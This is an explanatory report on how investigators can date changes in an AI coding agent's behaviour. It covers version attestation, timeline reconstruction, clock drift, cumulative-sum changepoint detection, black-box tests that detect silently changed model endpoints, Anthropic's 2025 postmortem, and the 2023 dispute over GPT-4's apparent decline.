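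EU law requires measuring instruments such as taximeters to keep evidence of any intervention in their software. *Practical security of evidence for regulated artificial intelligence modules* (Esche, Ho and colleagues, 2025) describes how guidance from the International Organization of Legal Metrology applies such a requirement to neural networks. The guidance's example uses version control to identify the network's structure and a hash over the weights, taken in a fixed order, to trace changes in behaviour. The guidance also recommends storing the weights themselves outside the instrument, because a hash can't be used to restore an old version for testing. Esche and colleagues note that this storage grows with every update and that the method needs access to the weights, which a company using somebody else's model doesn't have.

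A signed build adds evidence of where a file came from. The developer signs the digest of a software package with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed that package. Some build services also sign a statement of which source code they used, which links the package to a commit. But somebody who stole the key could sign a false package, and a package built from source code that already contained a harmful change would have a valid signature. A signature also doesn't prove that the package ran. A server may have had the new package on its disk while still running the old one in memory because it had not been restarted.

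Even with good digests and signatures, the investigator may be unable to connect a particular repair to a particular version. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing link model version attestation, which they define as a verifiable, timestamped connection between an observed behaviour and the model version, configuration, searchable documents and serving conditions that produced it. In their invented case of the financial assistant, the regulator saves transcripts and the version names that came with them, then learns that the provider has already updated the model. The regulator can't verify that the model it examines is the one that gave the harmful advice.

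In the June case, an attestation could be a signed statement attached to each response, containing digests of the weights and settings that produced it. The company could store these statements with its traces and compare May with June without seeing the weights. The provider's signature would prove only that the provider made the statement. To trust its contents, the company would need a check outside the provider's control, such as an independent auditor or hardware that measures which software it has loaded. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that the EU's AI Act suggests a need for attestation but doesn't define a concrete mechanism for it.

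### Putting the entries on one timeline

After deciding which records to trust, the investigator can convert them to a common format. Each entry needs at least a time, the machine whose clock supplied that time, the type of event and any identifier that links it to other entries, such as a request number. The investigator should leave the original files untouched, since conversion can introduce mistakes.

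Time zones often cause these mistakes. If the provider's release notes give 23:30 on 10 June in California, the release took place at 08:30 on 11 June in Berlin. A repair made in Berlin early in the morning of 11 June therefore came before the release, even though its recorded date is later. The investigator also has to find out what each timestamp refers to, because some programs record when a request began, others when it finished, and others when they wrote the log entry.

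Some records show the order of events without giving times. Dreier, Vanini and colleagues (2024) cite sequence numbers in databases and line numbers in log files as examples. Their method gives each source of timing information its own timeline and then connects the timelines, so an unreliable clock in one source need not affect the order of entries in another.

#### Correcting the clocks

Computer clocks drift. They regularly correct themselves over the network, but Rutgers University's *Logical clocks* explains that the corrections are imperfect and that the clocks keep drifting between corrections. Comparing timestamps from two machines therefore can't show which of two events came first if they happened close together.

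In *Was the clock correct?*, Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues (2024) explore time anchors, pieces of evidence that let an investigator check a clock's accuracy. An exchange between two machines can serve this purpose. Suppose the company's server sent a request at 14:03:10 and received the response at 14:03:20, both by its own clock, and the provider's server stamped the response 14:05:45. The provider must have stamped it after the request was sent and before the response arrived, so its clock was between 2 minutes 25 seconds and 2 minutes 35 seconds ahead of the company's.

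A second exchange on another day shows how fast the difference is changing. If the difference was about 2 minutes 30 seconds on 1 June and 2 minutes 50 seconds on 11 June, the clocks were drifting apart by about two seconds a day, and the best estimate for 6 June is 2 minutes 40 seconds. This assumes nobody reset either clock in between. With more exchanges, a reset would show up as a sudden jump in the difference.

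#### Using cause and effect

Where the clocks disagree, an investigator can often establish the order from what the machines did. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined a relation called "happened before" with three rules:

1. If two events occur in the same process and a comes before b, then a happened before b.
2. If a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, then a happened before b.
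3. If a happened before b and b happened before c, then a happened before c.

Suppose the company's deployment server sent the new system prompt to the harness at 10:00:00. By its own clock, the harness received the prompt at 09:58:30 and started a repair at 09:59:10. The repair began after the server sent the prompt, because the harness could only receive the prompt after that, and it logged the receipt before the repair. An investigator who sorted these entries by timestamp would wrongly conclude that the repair began first. The entries also show that the harness's clock was at least 90 seconds behind the server's.

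Similarly, if a trace contains a sentence that exists only in the new prompt, the engineer must have written the prompt before that part of the run.

Lamport's relation leaves some pairs of events unordered. If, at about the time of the repair, the administrator used a third machine to give the agent permission to run tests, and that machine had not yet exchanged messages with the other two, the rules don't determine whether the permission or the repair came first. The investigator should leave such events unordered unless their timestamps differ by more than the possible clock error. Many log viewers show all events in one list, which can suggest an order that the evidence doesn't support.

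An earlier event didn't necessarily cause a later one. The new prompt arrived before the repair, but the harness might have loaded its instructions that morning and kept using the old version until its next restart.

### Working out the configuration in force

Once the changes are in order, the investigator can reconstruct the system's settings at each moment. *Categories of digital investigation analysis techniques based on the computer history model* (2006) treats a computer's past as a sequence of states and events. An investigator who knew the whole sequence could answer any question about the machine, but in practice they may know only one state and have to infer the others.

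The usual method is to start with a complete copy of the settings and apply each recorded change in turn. Suppose a copy from 1 June shows the old prompt, medium reasoning effort and no test runner. The change records show a new prompt on 8 June and the addition of a test runner on 10 June. The predicted settings for 12 June are therefore the new prompt, medium effort and a test runner.

The investigator can test the prediction against a second copy, such as one of the backups that OpenClaw makes. If the copy from 12 June shows high reasoning effort, somebody or something changed that setting without leaving a record. The change happened after 1 June and no later than 12 June, and it is another possible explanation for the repairs. A match between the prediction and the copy is reassuring but not conclusive, because somebody could have raised the effort on 9 June and lowered it again on 11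 June.

### Testing possible histories

When some records are missing, the rest may fit several histories. In 2004, Pavel Gladyshev and Ahmed Patel published a systematic way to find those histories. The investigator describes the system as a finite-state machine, which is a list of the states it can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. Starting from the known final state, the investigator works backwards through every sequence of events that could have led there and discards those that conflict with the evidence.

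The June agent's test runner can serve as a small example. It has three possible states:

- Missing: nobody has installed it.
- Blocked: it is on the machine, but the agent has no permission to use it.
- Available: the agent can use it.

Installing the test runner moves it from missing to blocked. Granting permission moves it from blocked to available, and withdrawing permission moves it back to blocked. The settings show that it was missing on 1 June and available on 12 June.

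The test runner can become "available" only if someone grants permission while it is blocked. It becomes blocked when someone installs it or withdraws an earlier permission. The shortest history is therefore an installation followed by a grant of permission. If the administrator remembers granting permission but insists that nobody installed anything in June, no sequence of events in the model fits both her statement and the settings. DFIRE's *Automata Intersection to Test Possibility of Statements in Investigations* treats a similar conflict with a suspect's statement as a reason to investigate further. The conflict doesn't show that anyone lied, since the settings file or the model of the system could be wrong.

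Suppose a trace shows the agent running the tests on 9 June, but the only recorded grant of permission is from 10 June, and the clocks agree. Under the rules above, somebody must have installed the test runner and granted permission by 9 June, then withdrawn permission before granting it again on 10 June. The log would be missing the earlier grant and the withdrawal.

However, the company's software might allow an administrator to grant a permission the agent already has. The investigator would then have to add that event to the model, and a simpler history without a withdrawal would also fit the records. In both histories, the test runner is available by 9 June, so the investigator can rely on that date without knowing which is true.

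This method becomes difficult for larger systems. DFIRE, a digital forensics research group at University College Dublin, warns that even relatively simple systems can have a very large number of states. Twenty on/off settings allow more than a million combinations. An investigator would therefore model only the few settings that could plausibly explain the new behaviour, and might leave out the one that caused it.

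### When a change reached a particular request

An update has several dates. After its February decision about training, the provider might have finished building the new version on 20 May and begun releasing it on 9 June, while the company's requests first reached it on 11 June. The new version couldn't have run anywhere before the build date, and customers couldn't have used it before the release date. But it can explain a repair only if it handled the run in which the repair was made.

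The delay can also come from the company's side. An engineer may release a new prompt at 10:00, but a session that began the day before may keep using the old one until the evening. Two repairs made at noon could then have used different prompts.

#### Staged rollouts

Developers often release a new version to a small share of traffic and increase the share if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the old model repairs 5 per cent of faults that span several files and the new one repairs 45 per cent. The provider assigns each run to one version at random, and nothing else changes:

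| Date | Runs on the new version | Success rate across all runs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June | 0% | 5% |
| 9 June | 10% | 9% |
| 10 June | 25% | 15% |
| 11 June | 50% | 25% |
| 12 June | 100% | 45% |

The daily rate in the right-hand column rises every day because more of the runs go to the better model. Neither model changed, though somebody looking only at that column might think the agent was learning on the job.

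Any single date for this update gives a misleading comparison. If the investigator picks 9 June and uses 9 to 11 June as the "after" period, the success rate will be about 16 per cent (assuming equal numbers of runs each day), far below the new model's 45 per cent. If they pick 12 June, the "before" period will include many of the new model's successes. With a record of which version handled each run, the investigator can separate the old model's runs from the new model's and compare runs from the same day.

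If the provider assigns individual calls to a version instead of whole runs, the two versions' results are harder to separate, because an agent may call the model many times during one repair. If a quarter of calls go to the new version at random and a repair takes 20 calls, the chance that every call goes to the old version is 0.75^20, or about 0.3 per cent, so nearly every repair would involve both versions. A provider that finds a fault on 11 June may also return everyone to the old version for a day, so the investigator needs the full history of the traffic shares and not just the rollout's start and end dates.

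#### Why an unchanged version label proves little

The company may find the same model name in every log entry from May and June. Like OpenClaw's record of model changes, this doesn't rule out new weights behind the name. Even if the weights stayed the same, the provider could have changed the serving software, added its own instructions or sent requests to different machines. In 2025, for example, a routing fault sent some requests for Claude to servers that Anthropic had configured for another purpose.

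Labels are even less informative for systems that learn while in use. Esche and colleagues describe measuring instruments that could adjust their own weights using data from their surroundings. Two such instruments could leave the factory with the same software and version number and behave differently a month later. An investigator would need a digest of the weights in the specific instrument at the time in question, because the manufacturer's digest would describe only the weights it started with.

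A provider can rename a model for commercial reasons without changing its weights, serving software or settings, so a new name does not prove that the system changed.

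## Finding when behaviour changed

Once the changes are in order, the investigator needs to compare their dates with the date when behaviour shifted. No log records that date, so the investigator has to estimate it from a series of outcomes, such as the share of repairs that succeeded each day. That share rises and falls even when nothing has changed.

Suppose the company's agent attempts 100 repairs of all kinds a day and normally succeeds at 30 per cent of them. If the repairs are independent, the daily rate has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, and about one day in twenty will reach 38 per cent by chance. One good day is weak evidence of a change, and one failed task is weaker still. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function that passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 but failed one the next day, and suggests that the provider had silently changed its infrastructure.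 That is possible, but a model that picks its words partly at random can also pass one day and fail the next without any change.

### The cumulative-sum rule

A small but lasting rise is easier to see if the investigator adds up each day's difference from the baseline. The cumulative-sum rule, which factories have long used to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment, does this with one line of arithmetic:

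S_t = max(0, S_(t-1) + x_t - m - k)

Here x_t is the success rate on day t and m is the baseline rate. The allowance k is subtracted from each day's result so that days slightly above the baseline don't add up to an alarm. The sum S starts at zero and can't fall below it, so a long run of bad days can't hide a later improvement. The rule gives an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold, h.

Take a baseline of 30 per cent, an allowance of 4 points and a threshold of 23 points. If the true success rate rises to 38 per cent, the sum grows by about 38 - 30 - 4 = 4 points a day, so the alarm comes after about six days. Real results are less even, as in this invented record:

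| Date | Repairs per 100 | Change before the floor at zero | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | 33 | -1 | 0 |
| 5 June | 27 | -7 | 0 |
| 6 June | 36 | +2 | 2 |
| 7 June | 29 | -5 | 0 |
| 8 June | 35 | +1 | 1 |
| 9 June | 36 | +2 | 3 |
| 10 June | 42 | +8 | 11 |
| 11 June | 39 | +5 | 16 |
| 12 June | 37 | +3 | 19 |
| 13 June | 40 | +6 | 25 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on 13 June, but the rise began earlier. The usual estimate of its start is the day after the sum was last zero. Here that is 8 June, the day of the engineer's new prompt. The administrator added the test runner on 10 June and the provider's new model reached the company on 11 June, so a search limited to the day of the alarm would have missed all three changes.

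The estimate of 8 June isn't very firm either. If the success rate rose from 30 to 38 per cent in a single step, these results are about three times as probable with a rise on 8 June as with one on 10 June. That difference is too small to choose between the prompt and the test runner as the cause. The results are about 55 times as probable with a rise on 8 June as with one on 11 June, which is evidence against the provider's release having started the rise, although the release may have added to it.

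#### Choosing the allowance and the threshold

One way to choose k and h, according to the statistics software company SAS, is by the average run length, the expected number of samples before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real shift. Users commonly set k to half the shift they want to catch quickly, according to SigmaXL, another software company, so a rise of 8 points gives an allowance of 4.

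By a standard approximation, the settings above would produce one false alarm roughly every fifty years. Lowering the threshold to 10 points would make the real alarm come earlier, on about the third day, but would also produce about two false alarms a year. Both false-alarm rates assume that repairs are independent and the mix of tasks is steady, so a real company should expect more false alarms.

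Settings that work for one model may also fail for another. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers tuned alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. A cumulative-sum rule detected a scheduled change in 6 of 18 conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold rule, applied to a different measurement, detected 11 and 16 of the 18, but gave false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations where nothing had changed. These changes happened within conversations, not over weeks, but the company would be wise to test its rule on its own agent's earlier records.

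The investigator should also choose m, k and h before looking at June's results. Somebody probably asked for the inquiry because a number had gone up, and if the company tracks 50 unrelated numbers, a rule that produces one false alarm per number every 50 years will produce about one false alarm a year overall.

#### Giving a range of dates

A range of plausible dates shows the uncertainty that a single date hides. *Conformal changepoint localization* (Hore and Ramdas, 2026) gives a method for finding such a range in records that are already complete. Roughly, the investigator takes each possible date and checks whether the results before it could equally well have come in any order, then does the same for the results after it. If the early results on either side look different from the late ones on that side, the date is a poor candidate. The dates that pass make up the range, which at the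 95 per cent level will contain the true date at least 95 per cent of the time. The investigator doesn't need to know the success rate before or after the change. The method also worked in experiments on text.

An investigator who stops collecting data when an alarm goes off needs a different calculation, because the last few results were high enough to set off the alarm and so are not a fair sample. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) provides one, with a guarantee that holds only if the alarm was correct.

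Hore and Ramdas assume a single change with stable behaviour on either side. A staged rollout or a week with three separate changes violates that assumption. In those cases, the investigator should first separate the runs by version or configuration, if the logs allow it.

### When the mix of tasks changes

The cumulative-sum rule can detect a rise in the success rate, but the agent may not have caused it. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the shift may come from changes in the prompts, the users, the documents the system searches, the tools or the model.

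Suppose the agent always repairs 50 per cent of easy faults and 10 per cent of hard ones. In May, half the faults are easy, so its overall success rate is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 10 = 30 per cent. In June, a new team starts sending it simple faults, and the easy share rises to 82.5 per cent. The overall rate is now 0.825 × 50 + 0.175 × 10 = 43 per cent. This is a bigger rise than in the example of a real improvement, although the agent's success rate on each kind of fault hasn't changed. With the same settings, the alarm would go off around the third day.

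A change in the mix of faults can also hide an improvement. If the agent's success rates rise to 60 per cent on easy faults and 20 per cent on hard ones while the share of easy faults falls from 50 to 25 per cent, the overall success rate is 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20 = 30 per cent, the same as before.

The investigator can correct for this by calculating the success rate separately for each kind of task, or by applying June's separate rates to May's mix of tasks. In the example of the new team, that gives 30 per cent again and the improvement disappears. The investigator must sort the tasks by something known before the agent began, such as the number of files involved. Sorting them by how long the agent took would misclassify some hard repairs as easy, because a better agent would finish them quickly.

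Sorting removes only the differences that the investigator thought to measure. The staff in the June case began to write more detailed fault reports, so a fault that spans three files in June may be easier to repair than one that spans three files in May. A fixed set of tasks that the company runs every week avoids this problem. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, recommends testing every update on such a permanent set and on a fresh set that reflects new conditions. But a fixed set helps date the June change only if the company was already running it in May.

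### Detecting a changed model from outside

The company may also want to know whether the provider changed the model without renaming it. It can send the same prompts at different times and compare the responses, so that changes in the mix of tasks don't affect the comparison. This is difficult because most models give different answers to the same prompt. Researchers treat the comparison as a two-sample test, measuring how much the two sets of responses differ and calculating how often an unchanged model would produce a difference that large.

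The test's false-positive rate is how often it indicates a difference when there is none, and its power is how often it detects a real one.

#### Comparing the text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early test that needs only the model's text. They measured the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). The distance between two samples, A and B, is then:

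distance = average similarity within A + average similarity within B - 2 × average similarity between A and B

If the same model produced both samples, an answer in A resembles the answers in B about as much as it resembles the other answers in A, so the distance between the samples is close to zero. To judge whether a larger distance could be due to chance, the tester can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random groups and count how often the groups are at least as far apart as the real samples.

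The test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against alterations such as quantization, in which a provider stores the weights less precisely to save money. This was with about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints (addresses where customers can send requests to a particular model) offering Meta's Llama models, and it flagged 11 as different from Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

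The same test performed worse in a later study, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). It detected quantization of smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time, and usually close to 5 per cent, which is no better than chance for a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate. The study also found large distances between copies of one model, apparently because providers used different serving software.

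#### Comparing the probabilities

Before choosing each token, a model assigns a probability to every possible one, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest of these. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used these numbers to build a far cheaper test. They send the single letter "x" repeatedly, ask for one token in return, and average the log probability of each candidate token. The test statistic is the average gap between the two periods:

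S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before - mean log probability after|

If three tokens have means of -0.5, -1.5 and -2.6 before and -0.7, -1.3 and -2.8 after, each gap is 0.2, so S is 0.2. Averaging is necessary because the numbers vary between identical requests, depending on what else the server is processing and which machine handles the request. Random shuffling again shows whether the gap could be due to chance.

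Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small models. They scored it by the chance that it gives a higher reading to a changed model than to an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the test by Gao and colleagues and 0.878 for a set of algebra questions. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, running it every hour for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test and $332 for the algebra questions. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it did much worse with a form of fine-tuning that barely changes the weights.

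The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. For each endpoint, they compared 24 consecutive readings with the next 24 and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This strict rule should avoid most false alarms, but nobody knows how many of the 37 changes were real or how many smaller ones it missed. The method also works only if the provider returns log probabilities. Only 23 per cent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned them.

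#### Low-cost tests that need only text

Two tests from 2026 reach similar accuracy without the probabilities. The test in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks for "border inputs", prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. With the randomness setting at its minimum, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on a border input it varies between the two. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that only one of them appears.

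The tester finds these prompts by sending many short ones three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. In its simplest form, the test reports a change if a token appears in one period and not in the other. If a prompt has two equally likely tokens and is sent three times in the later period, an unchanged model will give the same token all three times in 2 × (1/2)^3 = 25 per cent of cases, so a single prompt produces far too many false alarms. The researchers therefore average the differences over five prompts. If the prompts are independent, each of the five will repeat a single token by chance in only about one in a thousand tests.

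This test scored 0.9 on the scale described above, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes that lasted at least four days. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had begun sending requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different, larger model on 29 January. The four-day minimum would have excluded an update that a provider reversed after two days.

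Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test resellers who may substitute a cheaper model for the one they advertise. They ask the model to pick from a short list of options, such as numbers or colours, because each model has its own favourites. For each of five prompts, they compare 50 new answers with 1,000 stored ones by a chi-squared test, which adds up (observed - expected)² / expected over all the options in both samples. This gives a p-value for each prompt, the chance of a difference at least that large if nothing has changed. They combine the five p-values as follows:

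T = average of tan(π(0.5 - p))

combined p = 0.5 - arctan(T)/π

A very small p has a very large reciprocal, so one prompt that provides strong evidence can outweigh several that provide little. If one prompt gives p = 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined value is about 0.005.

An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus a one-time cost of up to $0.96 to collect the stored answers. With a nominal false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the test made the right decision in more than 99.5 per cent of audits for each of the four models examined at different budgets. In those audits, the reseller served either the advertised model or one of 15 others for every request.

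#### What a detected difference means

All of these tests detect a difference, but they can't show whether the new version is better or what caused the difference. A quantized model is probably a little worse than the original and a retrained one may be much better, yet both may be equally far from it. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in the accuracy gap on programming tasks. Two versions that fail almost every task can be far apart, because they can give different wrong answers.

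It is just as hard to tell what caused a change. Miao and colleagues changed only a model's settings or instructions. When they asked DeepSeek Flash to answer in lower case, their test detected a difference at least 99 per cent of the time. Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to detect changes, and in one case the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. The provider had probably made a superficial change to how it turned text into tokens.

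The providers could have settled some of these questions but mostly did not. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply when asked about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. *Silent Updates* (2026) examines whether public documents let outsiders tell when a model changed, and warns that the model in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers are using.

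*RADE* proposes a simpler measure for a company that can run two versions on the same requests. It is the share of requests on which the outcome differs, for example because one version answers and the other refuses. This measure also doesn't show whether the new version is better or worse, and if outcomes depend partly on chance, even two runs of the same version will differ. An agent with a 30 per cent chance of success on every task will, on average, get different results in two runs on 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42 per cent of tasks. The company should therefore run the old version twice and measure how much the results differ before comparing it with the new one.

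If the company in the June case has suitable responses from before the update, detecting a change on 11 June would confirm that something changed on the provider's side that day. The company would then have reason to test the two versions on actual repairs.

### The three faults in Claude in 2025

Even a developer with full access to its own systems can struggle to date a change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three faults in the software and servers that run Claude made its answers worse for several weeks. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. The three faults overlapped:

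| Fault | Start | Models affected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix released from 4 September, complete by 16 September on Anthropic's own platform and 18 September on Amazon's |
| Servers produced corrupted text | 25 August | Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Reversed on 2 September |
| Software dropped the most probable token | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

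The routing fault sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that accepted much longer inputs. At first it affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. For customers who used Claude through other companies, the share peaked at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

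About 30 per cent of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. Some people therefore had a bad experience for a whole session while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other.

A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips caused the corruption. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer to a question in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

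The third fault surfaced when Anthropic removed a workaround in August 2025. It had added the workaround in December 2024 because its software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and removed it when it corrected what it believed to be the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. The bug appeared only with certain models and certain numbers of simultaneous requests, and could come and go depending on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

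#### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, so they often couldn't examine the failures. Each fault also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, because such changes were routine.

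The size of the affected share explains much of why the fault was hard to detect. Suppose Anthropic had measured success on 100 tasks a day with a normal rate of 30 per cent. If 0.8 per cent of requests were misrouted and all of them failed, the success rate would have fallen by about a quarter of a point, far too little to see against a daily standard deviation of 4.6 points. If 16 per cent of requests went to the wrong servers and their success rate halved, the overall rate would fall by 2.4 points. A cumulative-sum rule with an allowance of 4 points would still miss this, because a fall smaller than the allowance adds nothing to the sum on average. To detect the fall, the investigators would have needed to separate the results by server.

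An outside test would also have had trouble detecting the misrouting. At the original rate of 0.8 per cent, a test that sent one prompt an hour would have reached a wrong server on only about one day in six, assuming random routing.

A customer who began measuring Sonnet 4 at the end of August could have mistaken the September fixes for an improvement in the model. This account comes from Anthropic and relies on internal records that outsiders can't inspect. In the 2026 dispute over Claude Code, by contrast, an outsider had logs to analyse. Anthropic has since said that it will continuously run quality evaluations on the systems its customers use, and that it still needs users to report specific changes they notice.

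## Telling greater capability from other changes in behaviour

An investigator can use a lasting rise in the success rate to estimate when the agent's results changed, but not to determine whether the agent became more capable. The old and new versions in the logs worked on different faults, for different people, in different weeks, so comparing their capabilities requires running both on the same tasks.

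### The paired comparison

The investigator needs working copies of both versions. They test each one on the same fixed tasks, score it the same way, and try equally hard to get its best performance.

Equal elicitation is the hardest of these to achieve. If an engineer spent June adjusting the prompt to suit the new model, that prompt puts the old model at a disadvantage. It is fairer to try the same range of prompts on both versions, using practice tasks that don't count towards the result, and then test each version with the prompt that worked best for it. Both versions should have the same tools and computing limits if the claim is about the weights, but each should have its own if the claim is about the whole system. Anyone who judges the repairs by eye shouldn't know which version made them.

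Suppose the company has 400 old faults with automatic tests and runs each version once on every fault:

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 100 | 20 |
| Old version fails | 84 | 196 |

The old version solves 120 tasks (30 per cent) and the new one 184 (46 per cent), a gain of 16 points. The whole gain comes from the 104 tasks on which the versions differ, since (84 - 20) / 400 = 0.16. Its standard error is:

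SE = √(b + c - (b - c)² / n) / n

Here b is the number of tasks that only the new version solved (84), c is the number that only the old one solved (20), and n is the total number of tasks (400). The standard error is about 2.4 points, so the 95 per cent interval is 16 points plus or minus 4.7. With two separate sets of 400 tasks, the margin would have been about 6.6 points. Using the same tasks for both versions narrows the margin because a task that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other.

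If the versions were equally good, each of the 104 disagreements would be as likely to favour one as the other. A split at least as uneven as 84 to 20 would then happen less than once in a billion comparisons.

The 20 losses may be due to chance, since even two runs of the same version will differ on some tasks. Running both versions several more times on those 20 tasks would show whether the new one has become worse at any of them.

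Chance is unlikely to explain the gain, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the system produced it. If June's version has new weights, a new prompt and a test runner, any of them could be responsible, and separating their effects takes further runs. The interval also applies only to tasks like these 400. If the tasks all come from one program, the new version may do no better on another. And if the company had published the repairs, the new model's training data may have included them.

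### GPT-4's supposed decline in 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions. Many readers took the results as proof that GPT-4 had become worse. The dispute that followed shows how much the choice of tasks, prompts and scoring can affect a comparison, even when both versions are available.

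In the first version of the study, one task was to say whether a number was prime, and all 500 numbers tested were prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* by testing the models on 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime". A model that always answers "prime" without doing any arithmetic gets full marks on the first set and none on the second. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the models' behaviour had changed but that the study contained no evidence of a loss of capability.

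The revised study used 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent. This may not conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding, because they excluded numbers with a factor below 30, whereas the revised study drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95 per cent of which have such a factor. The March version could rule out 16,450 as a prime because it is even. It could probably handle easy cases like this and mostly guessed at the hard ones.

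The gap also depended on the prompt, which asked the model to think step by step. The March version's answers averaged 638 characters, while the June version's averaged four. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou left out the request for steps, the March version scored 59.6 per cent and the June version 51.0, a gap of 9 points instead of 33. The June version may have kept much of the ability but stopped writing out the steps it needed. To test that, an evaluator would have to look for a prompt that made it write them out again.

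On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52 to 10 per cent. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, and the testing site couldn't run them. With the extra text removed, the scores were 52 and 70 per cent, so a change in the scoring turned a steep decline into an improvement. (With only 50 problems, the improvement isn't firmly established either.)

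An agent that used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia matched the expected answer on 1.2 per cent of questions in March and 37.8 per cent in June. At least part of this rise was related to how the answers were formatted. In one case, the March version had found the right answer but had not written it in the form the harness required, so the harness returned an error. Investigators would have to read the failures to discover this.

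A small change in a score can hide many changed answers. On medical exam questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4 points, but 12.2 per cent of its answers changed. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

### Why a first success doesn't date a new ability

Without a preserved old version, it is tempting to look for the first successful repair in the logs and treat its date as the day the agent acquired the ability. But suppose the agent has always had a 5 per cent chance of repairing a certain kind of fault. Its chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is:

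1 - 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

It therefore has a 36 per cent chance of failing all 20 times, and its first success may come long after it gained the ability. The date of the first success also depends on how often people ask. If six such faults arrive between March and May and 20 arrive in June, the agent has a 26 per cent chance of first succeeding between March and May and a 47 per cent chance of first succeeding in June, even though it never changes.

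A series of failures can still put an upper limit on how capable the agent was. After n independent failures and no successes, the highest plausible success rate at the 95 per cent level is 1 - 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Twenty failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 14 per cent, and it takes about 300 to lower the limit to 1 per cent. The company's logs for May are unlikely to contain 300 attempts at one kind of repair, but investigators can replay the task that many times with a preserved version of the agent. Each attempt should start in a new session, because an agent that has settled on a wrong diagnosis may repeat it for the rest of a session.

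### Measuring success over many attempts

The usual measure of what a model can do with repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, use the standard estimator, which dates from 2021:

pass@k = 1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)

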